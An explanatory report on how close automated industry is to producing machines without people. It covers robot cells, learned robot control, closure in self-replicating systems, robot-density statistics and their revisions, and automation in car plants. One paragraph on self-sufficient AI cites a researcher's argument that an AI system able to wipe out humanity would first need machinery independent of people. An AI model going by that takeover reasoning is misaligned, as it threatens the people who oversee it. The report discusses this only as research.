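# How close automated factories are to self-sustaining machine production

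## What factory automation is, and what self-sustaining machine production would require

Factory automation is the use of machines and control devices to carry out manufacturing work with little human effort in each cycle. Much of it uses machines that are not robots, such as bottling lines, presses fed from a coil of steel, and computer-controlled lathes. Industrial robots, of which factories now use about five million, are more adaptable. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable, automatically controlled manipulator with three or more axes of movement. This is usually a jointed arm bolted to the floor. To make anything, the arm needs a tool on its wrist, a controller, and equipment that brings each part within reach and holds it still. Engineers call the whole arrangement a cell, and many production lines are rows of cells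 with transport between them.

### One part through a cell

Suppose the part is a cast aluminium housing, and the job is to press a steel pin into a hole in it.

A conveyor or a worker delivers the housing to a fixture, a rigid holder whose stops put every housing in the same place to within a fraction of a millimetre. Clamps then close on it. A proximity sensor, which detects nearby objects without touching them, signals that a housing is present, and switches mounted on the clamps signal that they have shut. These signals go to the programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that runs the cell by fixed, human-written rules. Many times a second, the PLC reads its inputs, works through the rules and sets its outputs. For example, a rule might start the pin program if a housing is present, the clamps are shut, the safety gate is closed and the arm is at rest.

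The robot's own controller now takes over. Its program is a list of positions, with commands such as "close gripper" between them. Sensors in the joints measure the arm's position, and the motors move it to the next one on the list. The arm fetches a pin, stops above the hole and pushes down. A force sensor or a camera then checks whether the pin is at the right depth. If it is, the PLC opens the clamps and the conveyor carries the housing away. If not, the housing goes to a reject bin, and after several rejects in a row the PLC stops the cell and turns on a warning lamp.

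The lamp is meant for a human worker. According to the technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, a trained worker typically programs the robot by steering its arm through the task with a portable control unit called a teach pendant. Other people design the fixture, write the PLC's rules, fill the pin feeder, pull out jammed pins, and find out why parts began to be rejected. OSHA (1987) already described the "corrective maintenance worker" as a type of employee that robots had brought into the workplace.

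### When the part lies two centimetres out of place

A robot's movements are predictable as long as the workpiece and the surroundings stay constant, according to OSHA's manual. The fixture holds the workpiece in the same position. If someone removes the fixture for cleaning and bolts it back 2 cm to the left, its sensors still signal that a housing is present, and the arm repeats its usual movement because the program does not measure where the hole is. The pin hits solid metal, the force on the arm exceeds its limit, the controller triggers a protective stop, and a worker has to come. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that industrial arms have surpassed human arms in strength and precision for over half a century, but because they could not see, engineers had to program every motion in advance, at great cost.

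Without AI, a camera and a hand-written measuring routine can find the edges of the housing, calculate the 2 cm offset and shift every stored position by that amount. Factories commonly pick up loose parts this way. The method works less well when the features are thin, shiny, flexible or hidden behind the tool.

In AI control, a model trained on data chooses the settings or movements, instead of a fixed program. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot cell controlled this way, run by the robot maker Neuromeka on an electric-motor line in Pohang, South Korea. The robot picks up a motor, threads three flexible cables into holes with 0.3 to 0.6 mm of clearance, and solders them. The motors lie on a table in random positions, so it is normal for one to be 2 cm out of place. A learned model takes the image from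 a camera on the robot's wrist and outputs the movement that should give the camera the correct view of the motor. The arm moves, the camera takes another image, and the process repeats until the remaining correction is below half a centimetre and half a degree. About eight minutes of recorded movements were enough to train the model for this step.

Even so, much of the cell is conventional. A fixed scheduler sets the order of the tasks, and the arm replays taught motions wherever the work is repeatable. A force gauge under the motor's seat detects when a cable has stuck, and the arm then backs off a few millimetres and tries again. In a run of 5 hours 10 minutes, the cell produced 108 motors, and 322 of its 324 cable operations succeeded.

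Robots with learned control can still fail when a part is misplaced, though. The models intended for the widest range of tasks are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested models that had scored above 90% on a popular set of simulated tasks, this time with the objects moved. The arms kept reaching for the objects' positions from training, and success mostly collapsed. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) investigated the cause in six models. The best at reaching moved objects, π0.5, closed its gripper on the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. The study then blocked, one at a time, two routes by which the instruction influences the arm. On a stricter count that began at 29 successes, blocking the route through the camera image cut successes to zero, while blocking the direct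 route from words to movement raised them to 64. So the model had usable information about the object's new position, but the wording of the instruction pulled the arm back to the old one.

Not every model has this weakness. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025), the related model π0 succeeded at cleaning a dish in 87% of trials with objects in the familiar layout and 85% with objects at random positions, while a smaller model's success rate at unzipping a bag fell from 22% to 3%. Much seems to depend on whether the training data included the kinds of variation found on the factory floor. A model trained with each object in only one place can end up behaving much like a fixed program. The Pohang engineers placed their motors at random when they recorded the training movements.

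### Four questions to ask of an automated factory

"Automated" can thus describe very different degrees of independence from people. Four questions separate them:

1. Execution: does a machine do the physical step?
2. Decision: does a machine decide how to do it?
3. Upkeep: do machines set up, maintain and repair the equipment?
4. Origin: do machines make the equipment and its inputs?

The soldering cell in Pohang automates execution and part of decision-making, but not upkeep. Learned models choose the delicate movements, and people set everything else in advance. A worker loads and unloads the cell every 12 to 15 minutes, restarts it after faults and inspects the motors. A worker's inspection also caught the two failed cables. Engineers spent over a year developing and installing the cell. Siemens also needed extensive engineering work to adapt π0.5 to the single job of putting a bag of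 accessories into a cardboard package at its factory in Erlangen, Germany. According to *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), this took repeated rounds of recording, sorting, training and testing, and 2,535 recorded episodes.

AI might take over some of the upkeep, beginning with diagnosis. *FactoryBench* (2026) gave six language models sensor recordings from robot arms, many with deliberate faults such as collisions and gripper failures, and asked what the machine was doing and how a fault would change its behaviour. None scored above 50% after correction for guessing. The models predate the current generation, and the test doesn't cover repairs, such as replacing a gripper, which someone must still do.

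A robot can solder successfully no matter who made its arms, cameras and solder, so a successful run is little evidence of self-sustaining production. At the Pohang motor factory, soldering took about half the time of its production stage, and automating it nearly doubled that stage's output. But a motor needs some 53 minutes of processing in all, so Kim and colleagues estimate the gain for the whole factory at about 5%. Soldering is only one of many steps in making a motor, and the soldering robot itself contains motors, gearboxes, bearings and chips. Each of these comes from another factory with its own machines, and those factories depend on steelworks, mines and power stations.

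The mathematician John von Neumann, who founded the theory of self-reproducing machines in the 1940s, recognized that self-reproduction becomes trivial if the machine is given complex enough parts. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982), the report of a summer study on factories that would copy themselves on the Moon, gives the extreme example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another robot that is otherwise complete. To avoid overstating such achievements, the study proposed four phases. In Phase A, a robot assembles a duplicate of itself from supplied parts. In Phase B, it also makes other useful objects. In Phase C, it receives only metal bars, sheets and ingots, so the system must make every part, including the parts of the machines that make parts. In Phase D, it starts from ore and soil. A factory where robots assemble robots, like that of the Japanese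 manufacturer FANUC, resembles Phase A with people on hand.

### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts, materials, energy and instructions that a production system can make for itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) gives a test for parts closure, which a factory fails if it cannot make every component of itself and its machines. Materials closure requires that the system can obtain and work every substance it consists of. Energy closure requires that it can generate enough power in the right forms, and information closure requires that it can command and control every process. NASA's team added that a system must be able to make each item in sufficient quantity and fast enough.

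Closure is hard to achieve because each machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own. Suppose each part requires, on average, *r* further new parts in the equipment that makes it. A system that starts with *N* different parts then needs *N*(1 + *r* + *r*² + …) in all. If *r* is below one, the total is *N*/(1 − *r*), which is twice *N* when *r* is 0.5 and ten times *N* when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is one or more, the list of parts grows without limit. One machine tool can make many kinds of part, including some of its own, which keeps *r* down. NASA's team concluded that full closure was possible in principle, but that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

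A system that can make most of itself may still be unable to copy itself. Studies of manufacturing in space put attainable closure, the share of itself a system can make, at 90 to 96%. The rest consists of "vitamin parts" such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They weigh little, but copying stops if a vital one is missing. Chips are the hardest to make because producing a few ounces of them takes many tons of equipment.

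Large industrial systems have come close to closure. Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, turned ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations into finished cars, and Freitas and Merkle credit it with nearly complete parts closure. That closure covered cars, a narrower achievement than also making the furnaces and presses that produced them. As an example of a system that makes its own equipment, Freitas and Merkle cite all US factories taken together, and they call such an economy self-replicating even though humans operate it. By that usage, an industry can reach full closure and still employ millions of people. Full automation is a separate condition in which no step of production, including design, repair, construction and mining, needs human labour.

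### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A lights-out factory, also called a dark factory, is all or part of a factory that runs for long periods with no one on the floor. Siemens' *Lights-out factory* stresses that people still supervise remotely and step in when alerted. It also says that the approach suits a standard product on a fixed schedule, and that many manufacturers may do better with a "lights-sparse" floor, where only certain operations run unattended. The term "lights-out" describes how one building runs for a limited time, and such a factory may still buy all its parts and spares from outside suppliers.

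For an industry to sustain itself without people, its machines would have to repair and replace everything that wears out, both in their own factories and in all those that supply them. This requires both closure and full automation. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, judges that no large part of the economy is close to this. She wrote in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that removing all the humans from any major sector would reduce its output by 100%, and that this has always been true. Modern farm machinery, for example, greatly increases the harvest but would stand idle without people.

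To grow, an industry must build machines faster than they wear out. If machines last ten years, it must replace about a tenth of its stock each year, and only what it builds beyond that is growth. Industry already does this with human workers, but whether machines could do it alone is disputed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that a whole set of factories, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines, would more plausibly copy itself collectively than a single robot would copy itself.

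If machines could make more machines without human help, the number of available workers would no longer limit output. Output might then double in as little as a year, on Forethought's tentative estimate, and most demand for paid manual work could disappear. Self-sustaining production also matters because AI systems currently depend on people. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, asks when AI systems and their machinery could survive and keep copying themselves if every human died. Until then, an AI system that wiped out humanity would also destroy its own means of support. In Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median estimate is fifty years. Lee expects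 specialised machines to take over 95 to 99% of a job and leave the rest to a person who has to be physically present, for example in a mine in Chile or at the top of a telephone pole. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to learn the rest too.

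## What statistics show about robots and human labour in manufacturing

The robot industry counts robots, and governments count workers and wages. One can use these figures to estimate how much human labour still goes into a product, but no statistical office measures how far production could run without people.

### Five million robots

Factories worldwide were using about 5 million industrial robots at the end of 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' (IFR) *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The IFR is the robot makers' trade body and the source of most published robot statistics. Sözcü's *Dünyada fabrikalarda çalışan robot sayısı rekor kırdı* (2026), a Turkish newspaper report on the same IFR yearbook, gives 5.08 million robots in use and 603,000 installed during the year.

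A 9% rise in the robot count amounts to about 420,000 robots. Factories installed 603,000, so some 180,000 of the new ones only made up for old ones that dropped out of the count. The International Federation of Robotics compiles its yearbook, whose previous edition was *World Robotics 2025* (2025), from data provided by suppliers and national robot associations. Nobody checks factories for robots that have stopped working. Instead, the federation assumes that each robot works for twelve years and then retires, which fits the 180,000 figure, since makers sold about 178,000 robots in 2013. The count therefore includes a robot that has stood idle since its car model went out of production, until its twelfth year, and leaves out a fifteen-year-old robot that still welds every day.

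China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total. The United States came next with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with 36,219, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. These five countries installed 80% of the year's robots, the same share as in 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025). India was sixth, with almost 10,500. Chinese manufacturers made 55% of the robots installed in China. The federation expects annual installations worldwide to reach 806,000 in 2029.

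The car and electronics industries each took roughly a quarter of the robots installed worldwide in 2024. The car industry's share is larger in the United States, at about 36% in 2025 (13,500 of 38,000 installations), according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases*, though car and parts makers employ only about one in twelve American factory workers. The food industry, metal and machinery, and electronics each installed about 3,000, according to the federation's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), with food installations up 30%. A few car plants can substantially change a country's total. Brazil's car industry installed almost 2,100 robots in 2025, three times as many as the year before and nearly half of the country's total. The federation thinks Chinese carmakers building there were the likely cause.

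### What robot density measures

Robot density is the number of industrial robots in use per 10,000 manufacturing employees. It allows comparison between large and small countries because it adjusts for economic size, which the International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia and Americas* measures by the number of employees. The federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives a world average of 152 for 2025, with South Korea at 1,066, Singapore at 873, Germany at 469 and Japan at 452. The United States ranked eighth with 323. These figures amount to about one robot for every 66 factory employees worldwide and one for every nine in South Korea.

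Robot density misses much of the automation in manufacturing because the International Federation of Robotics counts only machines that meet the ISO definition of a robot. Its figures leave out machine tools, conveyors and nearly all the equipment in a chemical plant. In a refinery, pumps and valves move the product through the plant without anyone touching it. A refinery with 300 employees and no robots has a density of zero, while a furniture factory with 300 employees and six robots has a density of 200, although people there may still do most of the work by hand. Density also counts a small arm that moves circuit boards the same as one that lifts a car body.

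The employee count can also mislead. If a factory with 100 robots and 1,000 employees hands its cleaning and maintenance to a contractor and moves 200 people off its payroll, its density rises from 1,000 to 1,250 robots per 10,000 employees. The same people may be doing the same work, but they now count as service workers in the statistics. Italy's density rose by 3.8% in 2025 although Italian factories installed 11% fewer robots than the year before. Innovation Post's *Nelle fabbriche italiane più robot della media UE* explains that both can be true because density reflects purchases over many years and also changes with scrapping and employment. No density corresponds to full automation, because the ratio goes to infinity as the last workers leave a plant.

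Robot density also doesn't show who makes or repairs the robots. South Korea has the highest density, and Chea (2025), in *Korea tops robot charts. But why can't it keep the lead?*, describes a body line at Hyundai's Ulsan plant where robots do everything and no human is in sight. Yet Park Chul-wan, a professor of automotive engineering whom Chea interviewed, said that Korea makes none of the high-end industrial robots at the frontier of the field and is mainly a convenient place for foreign companies to try out theirs. Park may be exaggerating, but Korea's density would be the same even if he were entirely right, because density measures only execution, the first of the four questions to ask of an automated factory.

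### Why the rankings moved

The International Federation of Robotics' November 2024 press release *China Overtakes Germany and Japan in Robot Density* gave 2023 figures of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees for China and 430 for Germany. The federation's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* gave 419 for Japan. China now ranks 19th, though its factories have not lost any robots, because the federation had based the earlier figure on too few workers.

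*China's Robot Density is Overstated*, a Substack post by ameliakmichael, finds the mistake in China's reported density of 470 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers by working backwards. China had about 1.76 million robots in 2023, so a density of 470 implies a manufacturing workforce of about 37 million. This is close to the 35.8 million in China's statistical yearbook, but that figure covers only "urban non-private units", a category left over from the command economy that excludes private and rural companies. The 2023 economic census found 105 million manufacturing employees and another 18 million self-employed. Dividing the number of robots by 105 million employees gives a density of 167.

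The federation corrected its figures in April 2026. *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026) gives China's robot density for 2024 as 166, instead of the 567 first published, which ranks the country 22nd in the world. The correction also lowered the 2024 world average from 177 to 132, because China has about a third of the factory workers in the count.

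The match between the federation's 166 and the blogger's 167 is partly coincidence. The blogger's figure was for 2023 and the federation's was for 2024, when China had around 2 million robots. A density of 166 would then imply about 120 million workers, so the federation seems to have counted the self-employed too. With employees alone, the density would have been about 190. Even after the correction, China's figure varies by some 15% depending on whether the self-employed are counted.

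China's density has since risen to 193, which is 147% more than in 2020, according to the German version of the International Federation of Robotics' announcement, *Roboterdichte* (2026). This implies a density of about 78 in 2020. Some copies of the English version omit the percent signs, which makes the increase look like 147 robots.

South Korea's published density also varied sharply, from 1,012 for 2023 to 1,220 for 2024 and 1,066 for 2025. Changes in the factories can't explain this. Korea has about four million manufacturing workers, so a density of 1,012 means roughly 400,000 robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* reports that Korean factories installed 30,600 robots in 2024. Even if no robots had been retired, that would have raised the density by at most 8%, but the published figure rose by 21%. For the density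 to fall by 13% the next year, factories would have had to scrap some 50,000 more robots than they installed, or hire more than half a million people. The federation announced the lower figure without mentioning the fall. The most likely cause is a change in the employment data, as in China's case, but the federation has not confirmed one. Without the 2024 figure, density grew by about 2.6% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is consistent with installations having been flat since 2019.

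| | Robots installed in 2025 | Density for 2023, as first published | Density for 2024, as of April 2026 | Density for 2025 | Employees per robot, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | 470 | 166 | 193 | 52 |
| United States | 38,500 | 295 | 307 | 323 | 31 |
| Japan | 36,200 | 419 | 446 | 452 | 22 |
| South Korea | 30,000 | 1,012 | 1,220 | 1,066 | 9 |
| Germany | under 25,000 | 430 | 449 | 469 | 21 |
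| World | 603,000 | 162 | 132 | 152 | 66 |

Korea ranks first on any of its three figures because Singapore is far behind. The corrections matter more lower in the rankings. The United States rose from tenth to eighth between the 2023 and 2024 rankings, but it gained one of those two places only because China was no longer ranked above it.

The latest world average may also be unreliable. It rose by 15% in a year, from 132 to 152, while density rose by only 10% in Asia (from 131 to 144), 5% in North America and 4% in the European Union. A world average can hardly rise faster than the averages of all its large regions. The stock of robots rose by 9%, so much of the remaining increase probably comes from another change in the employment data or in the list of countries. The blogger who found the Chinese error saw no reason to doubt the robot counts, which are more reliable than the employment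 figures.

### The people in manufacturing

Dividing a country's robot count by its robot density (robots per 10,000 employees) gives the size of its manufacturing workforce. The European Union's 712,000 robots and density of 240 imply about 30 million workers. The US density for 2023 implies 12.9 million, which matches the government's payroll survey, and Japan's for 2024 implies 10.1 million, against an OECD estimate of about 10.5 million. Adding China's 105 million employees and 18 million self-employed, and the other countries in the count, brings the total to about 330 million people working alongside 5 million robots.

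There are far fewer statistics on what these people do. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts roughly 2 million assemblers and fabricators, and about half a million industrial machinery mechanics, maintenance workers and millwrights, who install and move heavy machines. Not all of them work in factories. Fewer than 30,000 people work as programmers of computer-controlled machine tools. These counts understate the human work of upkeep, because many machine operators set up their own machines and the engineers who install robot cells often work for specialist firms outside manufacturing. Even so, they suggest that there is about one upkeep worker for every four assemblers, and replacing the assemblers with machines would add to the upkeep work.

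In the US Census Bureau's surveys of manufacturers, wages and salaries come to a little over a tenth of the value of factory shipments, and materials to more than half. Pay and benefits are nearly half of value added, which is sales minus purchases from other firms. Labour looks much smaller when measured against shipments because a factory's spending on materials largely pays wages at its suppliers and at firms further back in the supply chain.

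The *Harbour Report*, a survey of North American car plants by the consultants Oliver Wyman, put the largest carmakers at between 30 and 34 hours of labour per vehicle in 2007, including metal stamping, engines and gearboxes. In 2021 Herbert Diess, then head of Volkswagen, told staff that the company's electric car plant in Zwickau needed over 30 hours per car while Tesla was aiming for 10 at its new plant near Berlin. These comparisons are rough because some carmakers make their own seats and battery packs while others buy them, and a carmaker can cut its hours per car just by buying more parts. At 60 dollars an hour, 30 hours of labour cost 1,800 dollars, or 4% of the price of a 45,000-dollar car. The other 96% includes the labour that went into bought parts, so it doesn't measure automation.

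### What robots have done to output and jobs

If robots were quickly replacing human labour, output per hour should be rising quickly too. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, US manufacturing output per hour grew by about 3% a year or more from the late 1980s to 2007, but it has hardly grown since about 2010, while US robot density has roughly doubled. This doesn't show that robots are useless, because much of the earlier growth came from rapid improvements in the quality of computers and chips, which raised official output figures, and average growth fell when those improvements slowed. But with one robot for every 31 employees, and over a third of new robots going to a single industry, there are evidently too few robots to raise output per hour across manufacturing by much.

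Economists have tried to isolate the effect of robots by comparing industries, regions and firms. In *Robots at Work* (2018), Graetz and Michaels compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007 and estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour, around 15% of all productivity growth in those economies. They found no clear effect on total hours worked, though low-skilled workers' share of the hours fell. They estimated the robot stock from the federation's delivery figures, assuming 10% depreciation a year, so the result does not depend mainly on the federation's assumption of a twelve-year service life. The Chinese employment error does not affect the result either, because the study did not include China.

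In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. Each area's exposure to robots depended on its mix of industries. To separate the effect of robots from that of local booms and slumps, the study measured each industry's exposure by robot adoption in European countries. One more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 0.42% and the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, which is about three jobs lost per robot. In Germany, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) found that robots also reduced the number of manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs offset the loss and many workers stayed with their employer in a different role.

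*Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised their output by 20 to 25% within four years, and labour's share of their costs fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. They still took on more workers, while competitors without robots cut jobs. Firms with robots can grow at the expense of those without, so employment can rise at the firms that adopt them and still fall across the industry.

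All these studies are about adding robots to factories full of people. The largest effects they found are a few jobs per robot and a few percentage points of labour's share. Estimates made when there was one robot per 30 or 100 workers are a poor guide to what happens when the last workers leave, and none of the studies covers robots that learn their movements from data. They do show that robots have so far gradually changed the amount of labour used per unit of output in the plants that buy them.

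### The labour inside a product

Economists use input-output tables to calculate how much human work goes into a product, including the work of suppliers and their suppliers. These tables are official accounts of what each industry buys from every other industry. Wassily Leontief built the first ones for the United States in the 1930s and later won a Nobel prize for the method.

In an invented economy with two industries, a robot plant uses 1 hour of labour and 0.5 units of parts to make each robot. A parts plant uses 3 hours of labour to make each unit of parts. It also uses up 0.2 units of parts for each unit it makes, because its own machines need bearings and cutting tools.

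A unit of parts needs 3 hours of direct labour. The 0.2 units of parts used to make it needed 0.6 hours of direct labour, the parts used to make those needed 0.12, and so on. The series 3 + 0.6 + 0.12 + 0.024 + … adds up to 3.75 hours. Solving *p* = 3 + 0.2*p*, where *p* is the total, gives the same answer more quickly. The robot contains 1 hour of direct labour plus 0.5 × 3.75 = 1.875 hours in its parts, for a total of 2.875 hours.

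If the robot plant became a lights-out factory, with no workers, the labour in each robot would fall from 2.875 hours to 1.875, a cut of about 35%. The plant's own statistics would show no labour, but the parts for each robot would still take nearly two hours of human work to make. Halving the labour in the parts plant, with the robot plant unchanged, would cut the total by almost as much, about 33%.

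The calculation is the same for hundreds of industries. Let *l* be the list of direct labour hours per unit of output in each industry, and *A* the table of how much of each input is used up in making a unit of each output. The total hours per unit, *v*, satisfy *v* = *l* + *vA*, so *v* = *l*(*I* − *A*)⁻¹, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. An industry's total is zero, meaning its production is fully automated, only if direct labour is zero in that industry and in every industry that supplies it, directly or indirectly.

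The US Bureau of Labor Statistics does this calculation in its employment requirements tables, which show how many jobs in each industry it takes to deliver a million dollars' worth of a product to final buyers. Even its simple payroll counts show that US plants making vehicle parts employ more people (around 550,000) than plants assembling vehicles (around 300,000). Assembly is thus about 35% of the two together, which happens to match the invented case. That share is too low because some of the parts go to repair shops, but leaving out steel, glass, chips, paint, electricity, freight and imported parts makes it too high by a much larger amount.

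The total labour in a car can be estimated crudely from its factory price. All of that price is income for someone along the supply chain, and the US economy produces roughly 100 dollars of income per hour worked. A car that leaves the factory at 35,000 dollars therefore contains something like 350 hours of work, of which the carmaker's own 30 hours are less than a tenth. The estimate could easily be wrong by a third in either direction, because car supply chains use more capital per worker than the average business and because workers who make parts in Mexico or China earn much less per hour. Even so, automating all the work in a carmaker's own buildings would probably remove only a small part of the labour in its cars. The machinery industry, which would have to reproduce itself, is in a similar position. It employs about 1.1 million people in the United States and buys its steel, castings,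 motors and electronics from other industries.

Input-output tables also leave out the labour that went into making the machines, because they treat a press or a robot as an investment rather than an input to the goods it makes. If making each robot in the invented economy wears out a tenth of another robot, the total labour per robot rises from 2.875 hours to 2.875 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.2 hours. Growth models of automated industry use the same tables with the machines added back in, since machines are the main product of an industry that multiplies its own equipment.

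These tables have two further weaknesses as a measure of how close industry is to running without people. They average each industry, so a modern machine-tool plant and an old lift workshop may share one line. They also don't measure the labour used abroad. The bureau publishes a domestic version, which ignores the labour in imports, and a version that assumes imports are made exactly as they would be in the United States. Neither gives the actual hours that workers in Mexico spend on a wiring harness, one of the most labour-intensive parts of a car.

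## Car factories, from the press shop to final assembly

A carmaker's own workers spend about 30 hours on each car, spread very unevenly across the plant. The press shop stamps panels from coils of steel or aluminium. The body shop welds the panels into a shell, the paint shop coats it, and final assembly adds everything else, including the drivetrain, wiring, glass, seats and trim. Parts logistics, the work of bringing each part to the right place in time, takes place in all four.

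In 1986 Volkswagen put the automated share of the work at 90% in stamping, 80% in the body shop, about 40% in paint and 25% in final assembly, according to Heßler's *Die Halle 54 bei Volkswagen und die Grenzen der Automatisierung* (2014). Robots have since taken over most of the painting too, but final assembly has changed much less. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *How far can vehicle assembly automation really go?*, Werner Geiger, who runs the German consultancy Agamus Consult, puts the automated share of final assembly in Western Europe at 20 to 35%. Workers at BMW's new plant in Debrecen, Hungary, assemble the cars by hand.

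### Sheet metal and paint

Stamping suits automation because the die that shapes the part also holds it. A flat sheet drops into a die, the press closes, and an arm with suction cups moves the panel to the next die. The same dies make a long run of identical doors before anyone changes them. Workers mostly watch and maintain the presses.

The body shop joins hundreds of panels and brackets, each held by clamps as in the pin-pressing cell. Thin sheet bends a little, but the clamps force it into shape, so the weld gun can go to the same spots on every car. At the Ningbo plant of Zeekr, a Chinese electric car maker, hundreds of robot arms weld bodies in teams of up to 16, and the area can run with no workers and the lights off, according to The Star's *China has an army of robots on its side* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report. The plant opened with 500 robots and had 820 four years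 later.

Zeekr vice president Zhao Chunlin claims only "almost complete" lights-out production for the welding shop, in a Wall Street Journal video summarised by MotorBiscuit. People still go in to maintain the robots. Robots outnumber people there by ten to one, according to *We've been inside the Chinese EV factory where robots outnumber people*, which with 800 robots would mean about 80 people. The whole plant employs 1,700 people according to the same article, or around 2,500 according to a report by the news agency AFP, carried by SpaceDaily. The welding shop therefore probably has fewer than one in twenty of the plant's workers, and removing them all would barely reduce its workforce.

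Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, runs more than 700 robots in the body shop of its Beijing car plant, which finishes a car every 76 seconds. One large aluminium casting above the rear wheels replaces 72 parts and 840 weld points, KrASIA's *China's Xiaomi takes on Tesla, armed with 1,000 EV factory robots* reports. A casting machine can therefore reduce both the labour and the number of robots the plant needs. BMW's Munich body shop had 400 robots in 1982 and now has over 1,200, and the company expects more than 2,000 once it builds its new generation of electric cars there, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Humanising Automation*. Body shops were already largely automated in the 1980s, so much of that growth must reflect more models and more joints per car.

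Painting suits robots because they can follow a fixed path around a pre-programmed shape, and an error of a few millimetres matters little when spraying. Automation also spares workers the heavy protective equipment that spraying by hand required. People now mainly handle preparation, quality control and special cases. At Zeekr, workers run gloved hands over each body before painting to find tiny flaws, which are in different places on every car, and sand them away.

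### Cables, seals and trim

Six numbers, three for position and three for angle, describe exactly where a rigid part is. Once a fixture or a camera has supplied them, a robot can repeat a stored movement. No short list of numbers can describe a cable, which can hang in endlessly many shapes and takes a new one each time the gripper pulls on it. Rubber door seals stretch, and carpets fold. Jerald Roach, who heads final assembly at Hyundai's plant near Savannah, Georgia, told the Atlanta newspaper AJC that hoses, wires, carpets and trim panels do not always react the same way, and that a sense of feel is very hard to teach a machine (*Robots are everywhere in Hyundai’s Georgia plant, but they can’t do everything*, 2026).

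The wiring harness combines all of these difficulties. It is a branching bundle of cables that can weigh tens of kilograms. A worker has to spread it through the shell, push it through holes, clip it down and plug in dozens of connectors, often while leaning into the car. Pedro Pacheco, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Automotive Manufacturing Solutions that harnesses and cabin assembly are the "final frontier", and that in most cases only people can do this work, even in the most advanced factories.

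Variety also makes automation harder. Ten yes-or-no options give 1,024 versions of a car, and one line may carry several models with petrol, hybrid and electric drive. A worker can see that a bracket is different and pick another screw, but a robot needs a program, a gripper and a supply of parts for each case. If only one buyer in twenty chooses an option, the robot that fits it is idle for the other nineteen cars. Geiger therefore recommends automating steps that every car needs, such as fitting wheels, seats and glass.

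Robots are well suited to heavy, rigid parts, even in final assembly. Volkswagen's plant in Emden has fully automated the "marriage", in which the body is lowered onto the drivetrain and battery. The equipment recognises each incoming vehicle and adjusts its gripping points. Hyundai's engineers in Georgia give major components the same locating points on every model, so one set of machines can position them all, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Hyundai reshapes vehicle production at Metaplant America*. Carmakers have automated the fitting of softer parts later, one part at a time. In 2019 Volkswagen's Dresden plant began using robots as standard to fit the headliner, the fabric-covered roof lining, which Autocar Professional's *Volkswagen automates installation of headliner in the e-Golf* (2019) called a world first.

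Brent Stubbs, chief administrative officer of Hyundai's Georgia plant, told AJC that a typical final assembly shop has about 30 robots and the plant's has over 300, along with 500 people. Yet the automated share in that shop is only "nearly double" that of the group's other plants, according to Rocking Robots. Having ten times the robots for less than twice the automated share suggests that each further increase in automation takes more robots than the last. The comparison is rough, because the robot count is measured against a typical shop and the automated share against Hyundai's other plants. Stubbs may also be counting the self-driving carriers that move the cars, which are not industrial robots under the ISO definition. Assembly Magazine counts 300 of these carriers at the plant, separately from its 850 robots.

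### Bringing the parts

Moving parts between shops has become one of the easier jobs to automate, because racks and boxes are rigid and factory floors are flat. At Zeekr, robot carts haul aluminium ingots to the casting machine and panels to the welding lines, though a few people still drive forklifts among them. At Hyundai's Georgia plant, self-driving carriers guided by QR codes on the floor have replaced the conveyor under the cars, and other machines unload trailers. Hyundai also sends the parts for each car to the line as a kit, so workers have fewer decisions to make.

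These carriers make a plant easier to change. Roach says Hyundai added a hybrid model to its Georgia lines in two weeks, mainly by programming new routes. Its sister company Kia took about ten months to add electric cars to the conveyor lines at its own 2009 Georgia plant, though that was a larger change. People still have to unpack loose parts and put them in order, and Hyundai plans to start using its humanoid robots for this job in 2028.

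### What "percent automated" counts

Suppose an assembly line has 100 operations and needs 15 hours of labour per car. Engineers automate 40 short operations, such as tightening wheel nuts, that together took 3 of the 15 hours. The line is now 40% automated by number of operations and 20% by labour time. If the company counts only the operations it considers "key", it can report almost any figure up to 100%.

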